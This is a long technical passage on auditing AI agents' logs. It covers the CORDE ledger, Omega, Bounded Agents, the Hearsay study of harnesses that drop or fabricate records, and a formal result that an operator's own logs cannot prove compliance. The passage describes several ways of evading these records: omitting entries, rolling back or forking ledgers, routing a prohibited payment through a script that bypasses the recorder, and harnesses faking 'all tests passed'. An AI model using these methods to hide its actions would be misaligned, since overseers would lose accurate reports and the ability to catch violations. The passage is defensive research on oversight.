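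Suppose the primary executes declaration 940, the prohibited transfer, and confirms it immediately. The runtime sends the money, and the primary crashes before any backup has the entry. The new primary never received it, so the next harmless declaration becomes number 940. The reader would later find an unbroken series from 1 to n with no transfer in it. CORDE's ledger application therefore waits for the commit before it confirms. By default, CCF collects several entries or waits for a timeout before it signs, so CORDE has it sign after every update to keep the wait short.

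Reads have a similar weakness. Any CCF node may answer a read-only request from its own copy, and a backup's copy can lag behind. A backup that holds only 939 declarations would return 939 as the latest number, even if the reader sent a fresh nonce.

CORDE avoids stale answers by making each read a transaction that also writes. The primary adds this transaction to the log after every declaration already committed, and the ledger returns the snapshot only once the transaction commits. If a primary loses contact with the other nodes and they elect a replacement, the old primary may still execute the read on its outdated copy. But it cannot reach a majority, so the transaction never commits and the reader never gets the outdated snapshot.

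There is fairly good evidence that CCF's protocol works as intended. Microsoft's researchers wrote a formal model of it, checked the model with a model checker and compared it with traces from the running program. They found six subtle bugs in the design and the code before any affected production. This is not a full proof, which they thought would take too much work for a program that changes every week.

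### What the tests measured

Shiina and colleagues ran the agent in a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an NVIDIA H100 processor for the language model. The ledger had three nodes, each in its own confidential virtual machine. For the main test, they ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify, both with CORDE and with an agent that made no declarations.

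| Average per task | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
| Tool calls | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time spent on declarations | none | 0.80 s |
| Tasks solved | 13.28% | 13.28% |

CORDE added 0.44% to the running time, and one declaration took 43 milliseconds on average. In every pair of runs, the model received the same requests, made the same calls and gave the same answer, so differences in its behavior don't explain the overhead. However, the agent solved few tasks, and 23% of its attempts ended in an error. The percentage is also small because the model is slow. An agent that made one outgoing call every second would spend about 4% of its time waiting for declarations.

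In a separate test, the ledger levelled off at about 880 commits a second. With 64 clients writing at once, 95% of declarations took no more than 153 milliseconds. With 256 clients, that figure rose to 399 milliseconds and throughput did not increase. Each AppWorld task makes 0.12 declarations a second, so 880 commits a second would serve about 7,300 tasks at once. Howard and colleagues measured about 65,000 writes a second for CCF in 2023, but they used larger machines and each signature covered many writes.

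The best evidence that the runtime skips nothing comes from the tool server, which ran outside the enclave. It received 13,402 requests, and each matched exactly one declaration in tool name and arguments. An undeclared call to this server would have shown up as an extra request. This comparison would not detect data sent elsewhere, and nobody in the test was trying to evade the ledger.

Shiina and colleagues also deliberately made commits fail, and the tool calls and the replies meant for the provider did not go out. The reading program rejected altered and missing records, replayed snapshots, records that belonged to another user or another log, and signatures made with a different key. The proxies blocked all traffic when the ledger's identity did not match the expected one. The team does not present these tests as a formal proof of security.

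### If an auditor read the declarations

CORDE serves users who read their own records. An audit enclave could presumably take the user's place, though Shiina and colleagues did not test this. The enclave would send a nonce, receive n, check every number up to n, search the records for prohibited recipients, and release only the answer with n and pk_L. In the payment log it would find the transfer at 940, because the bank is outside the runtime's enclave and the request could not leave undeclared.

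The auditor would have to establish some things that a user gets for free.

- **Which runtime the agent used.** A user checks the runtime before sending it any data. An auditor arrives later, when the operator could point to a second runtime with its own harmless ledger. The auditor should therefore attest the agent's runtime and note pk_L before the agent starts work.
- **Which accounts the agent used.** The signed number n covers one user's series, not the whole ledger. CORDE assumes a login system that the provider cannot manipulate, but an operator under audit may well control it and could run the transfer under another account.
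- **Who can change the ledger program.** A CCF service has a group of members who vote on changes. Under the default rules, a majority of them can approve a new code version, and nodes that run it can then join and receive the service's private key. The public key stays the same, so a reader who checks only pk_L would not notice. The auditor should hold a veto, or check that the attested configuration rules such changes out.

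The ledger program would also need a rule that lets the audit enclave read a user's records. In CORDE the provider can read only the declarations addressed to it.

An auditor who reads the whole ledger still sees only disclosures. The agent makes no declaration when it reads a file inside its enclave, answers its own user or saves an encrypted conversation, so the ledger won't show which documents influenced a payment unless the agent fetched them from outside. The declaration also contains the request but not the reply, so it shows that the agent asked the bank to pay but not that the bank did. If the runtime crashes between steps 4 and 5, the ledger will list a payment request that was never sent. Listing too many payments is a safer error in an audit than omitting some, and the auditor can use the bank's statement to check which ones took place.

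A provider could also design the agent to declare encrypted text that only the provider can read. Shiina and colleagues assume that the provider will avoid this because the suspicious record would remain for later scrutiny. An audit program that searches for account numbers would miss an encrypted one, so it should report any contents it cannot interpret.

CORDE also assumes that nobody can copy or rewind the ledger's live memory. Restarting a node does not help an attacker, because the node loses its keys and its state. But if an operator could copy two of the three nodes just after declaration 939 and keep the copies frozen until the audit, the copies would form a majority with genuine keys and could answer a fresh nonce with n = 939. Replication does not protect against a stolen key either. Every CCF node holds the service's private key, so an attacker who extracts it from one enclave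 can sign for the whole ledger, whereas Nimble's receipts need separate keys from a majority.

If two of the three nodes fail for good, the log ends. No declaration can commit, so the agent can send nothing more, and no complete read can succeed, because a read also has to commit. CCF has a disaster-recovery procedure that can restart a service from a single copy of its log files. The procedure may lose committed entries, and the recovered service has a new identity so that users can tell it was recovered. CORDE does not rely on this procedure. A replacement ledger starts with a new key and cannot attest to the old ledger's contents.

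An operator could therefore hide the transfer by switching off two nodes, and the auditor would get the same error as after an accident. Shiina and colleagues rely on the provider wanting to keep its users' trust, but that motive is weaker for a company hiding a prohibited payment. They suggest mirroring each user's records as a future addition. Until then, an auditor could have an independent party read the ledger every evening and keep the signed records, which would limit the loss to one day's records.

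### Omega and Bounded Agents

Two related systems also produce a protected record of what an agent does. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a platform that runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and builds their logs there. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway that checks each tool call against the agent's permissions and its earlier actions.

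| System | What the record covers | When the record reaches storage | Main adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORDE | Data sent out, with recipient and reason | Before the data leaves | The provider |
| Omega | Starts and stops of agents, model calls, tool calls, policy decisions and results | In batches | The cloud company and untrusted agents |
| Bounded Agents | Every tool call the gateway permits | Before the call runs | A manipulated agent |

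Omega's log is broader than CORDE's and would help answer questions about how an agent reached a decision. Its claim to record everything depends on isolation inside the virtual machine. Agents run at the lowest privilege level and have no network access of their own. They must hand each call to a more privileged component, which checks it against the policy and logs it. But the prototype that Bodea and colleagues evaluated does not include the isolation between privilege levels. They measured its speed and the attacks it blocked, but not whether its log was complete.

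Omega can also lose the last entries in its log. Its logger collects entries in protected memory and writes them to disk in batches, and it doesn't require an entry to be stored before the agent acts. If the cloud company stops the machine after the agent makes a payment but before the next batch is written, the record of that payment is lost. Omega uses a trusted counter to detect old copies of an agent's long-term memory, but the counter cannot restore an entry that never reached the disk.

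With each result, Omega returns the "relevant log subset" to the user, who relies on the attested code to choose it correctly. Bodea and colleagues do not describe a signed total, like CORDE's n, that the user could check the subset against. They verified the attestation protocol with an automated prover. The proof shows that an accepted result came from a genuine Omega instance, but it does not cover the log.

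In *Bounded Agents*, the gateway commits a record of each permitted call to an append-only store before the call runs. CORDE uses the same order. If the store is unreachable, the gateway denies the call, as it did in a test with the store switched off. Muruaga concludes from this that the audit trail is complete, in the sense that "no executed action lacks evidence". This conclusion assumes that every call passes through the gateway and that the attacker cannot compromise the gateway, the store or the keys.

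Those assumptions are reasonable when the threat is an agent that has followed instructions on a malicious web page, because the agent does not run the gateway. They fail if the operator is the suspect, since the operator usually runs all three. Muruaga acknowledges that the records' hash chain alone does not reveal truncation, and recommends both a trusted store and an independently anchored head.

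The reported delay is at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of calls, but it excludes the time to write to the evidence store. It cannot be compared with CORDE's 43 milliseconds, which include the network and a majority commit. If an auditor ran the evidence store, the operator could no longer delete records from it. The operator would still control the gateway, though, and could give the agent a bank password that works without the gateway.

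## Hearsay: actions the recorder never wrote down

Counters, ledgers and witnesses protect the entries that a recorder writes. If the recorder leaves an action out, the chain, signatures and count still match the incomplete log. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them. *Completeness* means that every action the audit covers has an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of their flight recorder. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a design for signing an agent's session logs, a valid signature does not show that the logs include every session or that the recorded events are true.

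*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this gap in working software. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party cannot use its own out-of-court statement to prove a fact in its favour. The study appeared in September 2026, and a November revision added further tests.

### Sixteen frameworks without an outside check

A language model only produces text. The *harness* is the program around it that sends the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and writes the session record. In the agents that Dai and colleagues studied, the recorder is therefore part of the software it records.

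A review of the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenHands, SWE-agent, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, found none that keeps a tamper-evident record an outsider can check against something the framework did not write. Three got partial credit for an append-only audit log, but a reader has to trust the software that wrote it. The other thirteen have no such log.

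The team also rated each framework on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 1 is an append-only record kept by the harness, even if the harness adds its own hash chain. Level 2 requires a second writer outside the harness and a comparison of the two accounts. Fourteen frameworks scored 0, meaning they keep no durable record, or they rewrite or delete it in normal operation. Two scored 1.

A language model scored each item in three separate passes and had to quote the file and lines behind every score. A model from another company repeated the work and also found no framework with a full outside check. Human reviewers looked at this property in only one framework, where the two models disagreed. The survey covers only software with public source code, mostly coding tools, and an operator could add its own logging around any of them.

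### False records with valid hash chains

Dai and colleagues then modified a harness, the open-source coding assistant Aider, to write false records as it ran. In 14 of 28 runs, it never recorded the model's first reply. In the other 14, it added a closing paragraph that the model had not written, claiming that the agent had rerun the failing test and the whole test suite and that everything had passed.

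The hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs, because the entries were false or missing from the start.

SWE-agent, a harness that fixes bugs in code repositories, lost log entries without any interference. In 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread over 19 runs, are missing from the saved record. In 21 cases the model had requested several tools at once, which SWE-agent does not allow. In another 14 the call contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the other two losses are unexplained. SWE-agent reported these refusals to the model in its next request, but the record contains neither the refused calls nor the refusals.

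SWE-agent didn't run the calls it refused, so these gaps hide attempts, not completed actions. Missing attempts still matter for some audits. If a payment agent made a badly formed call to pay a prohibited account and the harness refused it, the log would show no attempt. An auditor who asked whether the agent had ever tried to make such a payment would get the wrong answer, even though nobody had meant to deceive them.

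The problem varied by model. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, 13 of 28 SWE-agent records lacked calls that the model had made, while with Claude Sonnet 5, four of 28 records were misleading. Across the study's three main sets of runs, the team counted 33 of 365 unaltered records that could mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

### What readers noticed

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record. They made 115 altered copies of real records, deleting, rewriting or inventing one entry in each. Three language models and twenty human volunteers judged each altered copy and each original on its own. Three of the volunteers judged each copy, and the majority decided.

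| Reader | Altered copies noticed | Clean copies wrongly flagged | Deletions noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.7% | 5.2% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.2% | 41.7% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.7% | 20.0% | 22% |
| People | 36.5% | 9.6% | 35% |

Gemini scored high mostly because it tended to call records altered. Where the alteration was small, it flagged 97% of the altered copies and 83% of the clean ones. The other models and the volunteers found deletions harder to notice than inventions, and deletions matter most when an operator wants to hide a payment.

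When the same models had the record of a run, they named the software fault 74% to 91% of the time, compared with 3% to 17% when they saw only the final code. But they overrated their evidence. Claude reported that 87% of its citations rested on more than the agent's own words, but the figure was 69% in a mechanical check. For Gemini, the two figures were 96% and 41%. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to text that the harness had not written, and all of that text came from two files that the researchers had added.

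Direct questions helped Claude detect invented entries but hardly helped it detect missing ones. When the team asked whether each Aider record was a faithful account, Claude rejected all fourteen that contained the false paragraph. It rejected seven of the fourteen with a missing reply, but also five of thirteen honest records.

### A second writer at two boundaries

Dai and colleagues concluded that a check needs a second account from a different writer and a comparison that does not depend on a reader's judgment. Their second writer collects its account at two points that a harness must pass through to do any work.

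- **Model traffic.** A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply.
- **The environment.** The sandbox, the closed-off system in which the agent works, logs every process that starts and every file that changes.

Both feed an append-only, hash-chained *ledger* outside the harness, and a public service timestamps the ledger's latest row. Another small program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so later edits show up.

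The comparison divides both accounts into *units*. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output as the model received it. The comparison then checks the units in both directions.

1. The *query* takes each unit in the ledger and looks for it in the harness's record. If it is missing there, the harness left something out.
2. The *reverse check* takes each unit in the record and looks for it in the ledger. If it is missing there, the harness invented or rewrote something.

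Both checks match text mechanically. The system takes about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format and a short list of exemptions for text that a harness itself legitimately writes. On the 28 false Aider records, the query found all 14 missing replies and the reverse check found all 14 invented paragraphs.

The query could also expose the omitted transfer in the payment example, which the agent sent through a script that bypassed the recorder. The model had to ask the harness to run the script, and the proxy recorded that request in the ledger. If the operator claims that its log covers every tool call, the query will return the request from the ledger with no matching entry in the log.

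The checks miss some unrecorded actions. They don't compare the list of processes with the record, because most harness records have no matching entries. If the harness's own code made a payment without a request from the model, the ledger might contain a trace of it, but neither check would report it.

### Tests on records the team had not seen

An auditor will usually have a single record and no clean original to compare it with, and needs rules that existed before the record arrived. The table shows the three sets of records that come closest to this situation, with the number of alterations reported out of the number made.

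| Runs | Deletions | Rewrites | Inventions | Total | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two further harnesses with GPT-5.5 | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The last column covers the reverse check. The query also reported gaps in some clean records, but those were real omissions, such as SWE-agent's lost calls.

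The single false alarm in the first row makes the reverse check look better than it is, because the team wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The second row is stronger evidence, since the team settled all the rules and exemptions before the first run. To check that the rules were not too lenient, they compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the reverse check flagged every one.

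The third row includes a correction because the team's preregistered scoring program could not properly read one harness's database export and found only three of its eight deletions. After the export was decoded, the query found all eight.

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and asked it to get false entries past the checks. This exposed one weakness, which they fixed with a small change.

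A harness could also deceive the model itself, in which case the false statement enters the model traffic and the two accounts agree. The team built this case by modifying mini-SWE-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent, to replace the output of a failed task test with a passing result before the model or the record received it. This happened in 11 of 14 runs. The environment log still had the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes, which indicated a failure. A check of exit codes flagged all 11 runs and none of 14 ordinary ones. Without the environment log, the ledger would have supported the false account.

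### Who runs the second writer

*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, treats the harness as the adversary and assumes that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. In an audit, the operator usually runs the sandbox. An operator who owns the ledger's database can remove its protections and delete rows. The public timestamp limits later rewriting, but it does not stop an operator from withholding a row before the timestamp.

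The model's provider can supply some outside evidence, because it keeps its own copy of each call. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in the second row of the table. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks gave the same results when run on the provider's copies. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies, all identical to the ledger.

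The team fetched each copy by the call's identifier, which confirms only the calls they asked for. To find calls that the operator had deleted from the ledger, an auditor would need the provider's own list of every call from the operator's accounts. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider has such a list. In that case, the auditor could require that a third party run the proxy, or that the proxy run in an enclave whose code and ledger the operator cannot change. Dai and colleagues tested neither arrangement.

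*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), which discusses agents that work with little supervision, recommends that audit results include who did the checking, what evidence they used and how independent they were of the party that acted, rather than just the word "verified".

The test conditions were also easier than most deployments. The runs covered only fourteen different coding tasks, and each run lasted at most seven minutes. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the proxy was the sandbox's only network exit, so no traffic could bypass the ledger. A payment agent has to reach a bank, a mail server and probably many websites. Each route would need its own logging point, and actions taken through a route without one could go unrecorded.

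### Two histories with the same log

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in general that an operator's own records, however well protected, cannot support a claim of compliance. They first set out what makes a claim checkable. The parties must fix four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Every payment the agent made in March went to an account on version 3 of the approved list" could meet this requirement, but "Our agent is safe" does not.

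The model has two kinds of writer. The *audited party* is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It can omit actions but never records one that did not happen. An *independent writer*, such as a bank or a mail gateway run by others, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party cannot alter those records.

A *world* is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true. Let R(w) be the records that a rule f reads in world w. If two worlds have the same records, the rule has to give the same answer in both:

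if R(w₁) = R(w₂), then f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂))

In the payment log with an omission, these could be the two worlds.

- **World 1.** The agent took the 959 actions in the log, and every payment complied with the policy.
- **World 2.** The agent took the same 959 actions and also sent the prohibited transfer through a script, which the recorder never saw.

The auditor receives the same 959 entries in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

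Signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints do not change this. The operator signs the same entries in both worlds, the chain ends in the same head, and honest witnesses countersign the same checkpoint. An audit enclave does not help either, because it proves that f ran correctly on R, and R is identical in the two worlds. The proof shows that if a further violation could have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule that reads those records can return "supported".

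The proof does not apply if an independent record would have shown the transfer, because the two worlds would then have different records. That record could be a bank statement for the account, or a ledger like CORDE's that must store each request before it leaves. The conditions that Zhao and colleagues set out are necessary but not sufficient. An auditor with a bank statement still has to know that the agent could not have paid from another account.

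The model assumes that the audited party never invents an action, yet Dai and colleagues had a harness invent a test run. Without this assumption, the impossibility result would still hold, because more histories would fit the same records and support would be even harder to establish. Findings of violation would be weaker, since an entry in the operator's log would no longer prove that the action took place. This hardly matters for a prohibited payment, because an operator has little reason to invent one. For a claim that the agent performed a required check, however, the auditor needs an independent record of the check.

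### Supported, contradicted and undecidable

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with invented records from a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The checkable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each must be covered by an earlier approval that names the recipient and the attachment and was given by a signed-in person. The auditor compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's list of every delivery and a separate authorization server's list of every approval.

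| Verdict | When it is correct | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing approval, the list of approvals must be complete. | The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The complete approval list has nothing for it, and the agent's log shows only a confirmation in its own chat window. |
| Supported | Independent evidence shows that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each action complied. | Every relevant delivery in the gateway's complete log matches an approval. |
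| Undecidable | Neither of the other verdicts is justified. The auditor names the missing record. | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. Other people may use that account, so the sender of the fourth is unknown. |

A single authenticated violation can contradict a claim even if half the log is missing, but supporting a claim requires evidence about every action, including those the operator would prefer to leave out. In the payment example, entry 940 is enough to contradict the claim. Hiding that entry can change the verdict to undecidable, but not to supported.

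An operator with something to hide is much better off if the audit finds a claim undecidable than if it finds the claim contradicted. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when the record doesn't show what happened, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation. An audit contract could settle this in advance, for example by requiring the operator to obtain the missing record or stop using the agent for payments until it can. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting a lost log as a record-keeping failure, separate from the verdict on the claim.

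Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. An Internet-Draft on identity management for agents requires tamper-evident audit records, which addresses only integrity. Zhao and colleagues propose that standards should also require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. No experiment has tested this proposal. They suggest one in which researchers would plant violations, delete or re-sign records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

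### What a second record exposes

The second writer in *Hearsay* keeps every request to the model. For a payment agent, those requests would contain the invoices it read, the emails it answered and any customer data in them. The ledger must hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. The prototype stored 2.78 times as much because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. Dai and colleagues used public code and synthetic data, so their experiments did not involve confidential information.

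Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that stronger evidence means keeping more records for longer. They advise limiting tamper-evident logging to the records that matter for the audit. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the payment claim, those fields could be the amount, the recipient's account, the time and an identifier that links the entry to the agent's log.

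A narrow record exposes less customer data but lets the auditor check less. A list of payments can show that the agent paid a prohibited account, but not whether it tried and failed, or which document led it to pay. If the auditor needs to know those things, a third party could keep the full ledger and send it only to an audit enclave, which would run both checks and release the discrepancies. The third party would then hold the customer data, and the operator may find that no more acceptable than giving it to the auditor. If the auditor only needs to check payments, the bank's own record is probably better, since the bank already has the data.

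## One audit query worked through, from commitment to verdict

An audit needs several mechanisms because a bank statement does not list the emails the agent sent, and a ledger's receipt does not cover actions that never reached the log. The procedure below combines published mechanisms to audit the payment agent, but nobody appears to have built or tested the whole procedure.

### What the auditor settles before the agent starts

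Before the first entry, the auditor notes three things, so that the operator cannot choose them later.

- **The log's identity, L.** This consists of the ledger's identifier, the label of the agent's log within it, and the recorder's public key.
- **The programs.** The auditor keeps the expected measurements of the recorder and the audit program.
- **The independent record.** The operator lists every bank account from which the agent can pay, and the bank agrees to send signed statements directly to the auditor.

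If several auditors or customers rely on the same log, they should all see the same ledger key and expected measurements. Shiina and colleagues suggest publishing them in a separate transparency log, as Apple does for its Private Cloud Compute service.

In this example, an independent company runs a ledger like Nimble. The recorder runs in an enclave and appends each signed log head to the ledger before the payment tool releases any money. A witnessed transparency log could replace the ledger.

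An auditor who arrives after the agent has been running for a year has to accept the identity the operator declares. The auditor's best chance of finding a second log is then the bank statement.

### The query in eight steps

The previous audit ended at entry 700, and the auditor kept its report, which contains h_700. The log now has 960 entries, and entry 940 is the prohibited transfer.

1. The auditor writes a request, P. It names the audit program, L, the period (from entry 1 to the latest entry in the ledger), version 3 of the approved-accounts list, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor chooses a random 32-byte nonce, N, computes c = H(P ‖ N), and registers c in a public transparency log. Nobody can work out P from c without knowing N.
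2. The operator starts the audit enclave. The auditor sends N, checks the attestation, and sends P and the pair (700, h_700) through the encrypted channel.
3. The enclave asks the ledger for the latest head under L and includes N. The ledger returns 960 and h_960 with a receipt. The enclave checks the receipt, N and the recorder's signature on the head.
4. The host supplies the log. The enclave recomputes the hash chain from the first entry, confirms that the entries carry the numbers 1 to 960 once each, and compares the result with h_960.
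5. The enclave compares its own value at entry 700 with the auditor's h_700.
6. The program checks every payment against the approved list and finds that entry 940 went to an account that is not on it.
7. The auditor passes the bank's signed statement to the enclave, which compares it with the log. Suppose both contain 212 payments.
8. The enclave signs the report:

   Sign(c ‖ L ‖ 1–960 ‖ h_960 ‖ h_700 ‖ N ‖ 212 of 212 matched ‖ "prohibited transfer at entry 940")

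Step 5 is a backup check. If the ledger works correctly, h_960 already commits to all the earlier entries. But if someone has broken into the ledger since the last audit and rewritten entry 650, the new chain will have a different value at entry 700.

In step 7, the program has to match individual payments in both directions, because a missing payment and an invented one could cancel out in the totals. Matching requires an identifier that appears in both records, so the recorder should put one in each order it sends to the bank. In Zhao and colleagues' invented email case, the agent's log lacked such an identifier for one email, and they recommend recording it on every send. A few payments may still fail to match for innocent reasons. The bank may not have booked the latest ones yet, or the recorder may have crashed after writing an entry but before the payment went out. The program should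 list these payments for the auditor to follow up.

The signed fields prevent misuse of the report. Without c, the operator could present the answer to an easier question. Without L, it could present the answer for another agent. Without the range, it could present an answer about entries 1 to 939 as an answer about the whole log. N prevents the operator from reusing an old report, and h_960 gives the next audit its starting point.

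The verdict is that the records contradict the claim of compliance. If the agent had sent the prohibited transfer through a script that bypassed the recorder, the log would have 959 entries and pass steps 3 to 5. But the bank statement would show 212 payments and the log only 211, with the prohibited transfer missing from the log.

### Five manipulations against each mechanism

The table shows what an auditor would catch with each mechanism alone. Replay can involve reusing an old log segment or an old audit answer, and the two need different checks.

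| Mechanism | Truncation | Rollback | Replay | Fork | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested program with a nonce | No: the log is ordinary input | No: the old state is authentic | Old answers only, if the signature covers the nonce | No: copies attest alike | No: attestation covers only the program |
| Signed hash chain | No: a shorter chain verifies | No: the old chain verifies | Segments from other sessions only, if each chain starts from a session value | No: both branches verify | No: the chain links only what the recorder wrote |
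| Monotonic counter, including ROTE | Yes, if the recorder reports the count | Yes | Old segments only | Partly: a copy that never writes does not consult the counter | No: nothing raised the counter |
| Nimble | Yes | Yes | Old segments only | Yes, if the auditor noted the ledger's identity | No: the recorder appended nothing |
| Periodic anchors | Up to the last anchor | Up to the last anchor | Anchored segments only | Up to the last anchor | No: anchors cover only recorded events |
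| Witnessed transparency log | Yes, with a recent checkpoint | Yes, with a recent checkpoint | Old segments only | Yes, if enough witnesses are honest | No: a withheld entry needs no receipt |
| CORDE | Yes | Yes | Old segments only | Yes, if the reader knows the ledger's key | Only for data sent through its runtime |
| Bank statement | Payments only | Payments only | Old segments only, if their payments differ | Only if the branches differ in payments | Payments from known accounts only |
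| Combined procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the auditor fixed L in advance | Payments from known accounts only |

The last row assumes that the operator cannot break into the recorder's enclave, which may be on hardware the operator owns. An operator who extracted the recorder's signing key could pay the prohibited account and append a harmless entry in place of the transfer. The ledger would accept that entry because its signature would be valid. The effect would be the same as omitting the transfer from the log, and only the bank statement would reveal it.

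### Limits on questions that survive a restart

The audit enclave in this procedure keeps no state between audits. The auditor supplies h_700, so the host has no old saved state to restore. However, the auditor should not be relied on to keep every kind of state. For example, a limit on how much the auditor may learn protects the operator, and the auditor would gain by resetting the record of what it has already learned.

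Agentic Witnessing limits each session to 40 questions. It deliberately keeps no memory between sessions, so that malicious instructions in one audit cannot affect the next. The audited party starts each session, so it can count the sessions itself. If it allows ten, at up to 80 bits each, the answers can reveal up to 800 bits. If a third party or the auditor runs the enclave, the count needs protection from that host.

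A reset can reveal what noisy answers are meant to hide. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to each answer so that a reader can hardly tell whether any particular record was in the data. Each answer uses up part of a fixed *privacy budget*. In *Elephants Do Not Forget* (2024), an attacker reset such a budget in an SGX enclave by restoring the original budget file whenever the budget ran out, then repeated each query and averaged the answers to reduce the noise.

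If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n answers has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 20 payments, the average of 100 answers has a standard deviation of 2 payments.

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's design for analysing data from many phones without letting Google read any one person's data. The design ties the budget to the key that decrypts the data.

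1. An attested program called the *ledger* generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its memory.
2. Each phone checks the ledger's attestation and encrypts its data so that only the ledger can unlock it. The data carry a policy that names the programs that may read them and how many times each may do so.
3. An analysis program in another enclave asks the ledger to unlock the data. The ledger checks the program against the policy and records the use.

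Anyone who restarts the ledger to erase its record of past uses also erases the private key, which makes the data unreadable. A second ledger started separately has a different key, so it cannot decrypt the data either.

An operator could encrypt a copy of its log for such a ledger and allow the audit program 40 reads. A crash would do less harm than it does with phone data, because the operator still has the original log and can encrypt it again for a new ledger. The auditor would get a new budget only if the operator agreed. The design is harder to run on several servers. Eichner and colleagues note that protecting the record against rollback and forks is straightforward in one server's memory but more complicated once the record has to survive a failure.

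Repeating the same noise in each answer doesn't solve the problem, because whoever chooses the input can compare the answers for two slightly different inputs. Eichner and colleagues give the example of running an analysis with and without one person's data and subtracting. An auditor could likewise ask for the number of payments in entries 1 to 939 and then in entries 1 to 940. If the answers are 207 and 208, entry 940 is a payment. A limit should therefore count queries over overlapping ranges together.

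The enclave also has to deduct from the budget before the computation starts. According to *MammothDP*, the defence proposed in *Elephants Do Not Forget* updates the trusted store only afterward, so an attacker can start a computation, time it, kill the enclave before the update, and repeat this without limit. In a test with tiny datasets of about three records, running time alone identified 29% of the models trained with one extra record and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others.

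*MammothDP* reverses the order. The enclave adds the new input to a hash chain and writes the result to the trusted store before it computes anything. After a crash, it accepts only the same input and reuses a random seed fixed at its first start, so the noise is the same too. The store only needs to support reading and writing a value, which an ordinary TPM can do.

An audit enclave could work the same way. It would store the hash of each question and raise the count before looking for the answer. After a crash, it would answer only the last question it had recorded. If someone started two copies with separate counts, the copies could together answer 80 questions, so both should share one count stored outside them.

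### Reruns and unreported results

An operator can run an audit several times and show only the result it likes. An ordinary program gives the same answer every time it reads the same log, so rerunning it helps the operator only if something else changes, such as the range of entries, the version of the approved list, the random noise or a language model's output. The request P fixes the range and the list, but a language model's output can still vary between runs.

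In Rowstron's tests, 29% of the answers about the code alone changed when the verifier received the wrong paper. Suppose that each new run has a 29% chance of turning an unfavourable verdict into a favourable one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one favourable verdict in five runs is

1 − 0.71⁵ ≈ 0.82

The register from step 1 makes this visible, because every audit that begins leaves a value c in a public log. If the register holds twelve values under the operator's name and the operator can show only eleven reports, a reader can ask for the missing one. When the operator commissions the audit itself, the audit program should not read the agent's log until it has a receipt for c, so that every run is registered. The register also makes it harder for an auditor to ask 40 questions and publish only the most damaging answer.

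Researchers register experiments for the same purpose. Dai and colleagues registered theirs before running them and reported every failed prediction, in both the earlier and later experiments. In the later ones, 45 of 59 predictions held as written. A reader who saw only those 45 would overestimate how reliable the predictions were.

Even with registration, an operator can still choose a convenient moment for the audit. The operator owns the log, so it can run the query privately, without an attested report, and commission the official audit only when the answer is good. The audit dates should therefore be set in advance, or the auditor should choose them without notice.

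### Erased payloads, expired entries and truncation

Some entries disappear for lawful reasons. Suppose entry 905 records an email to a customer who later asks the operator to delete their personal data. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the chain covers only the event records, so the operator can destroy the separately stored payload and the chain will still verify.

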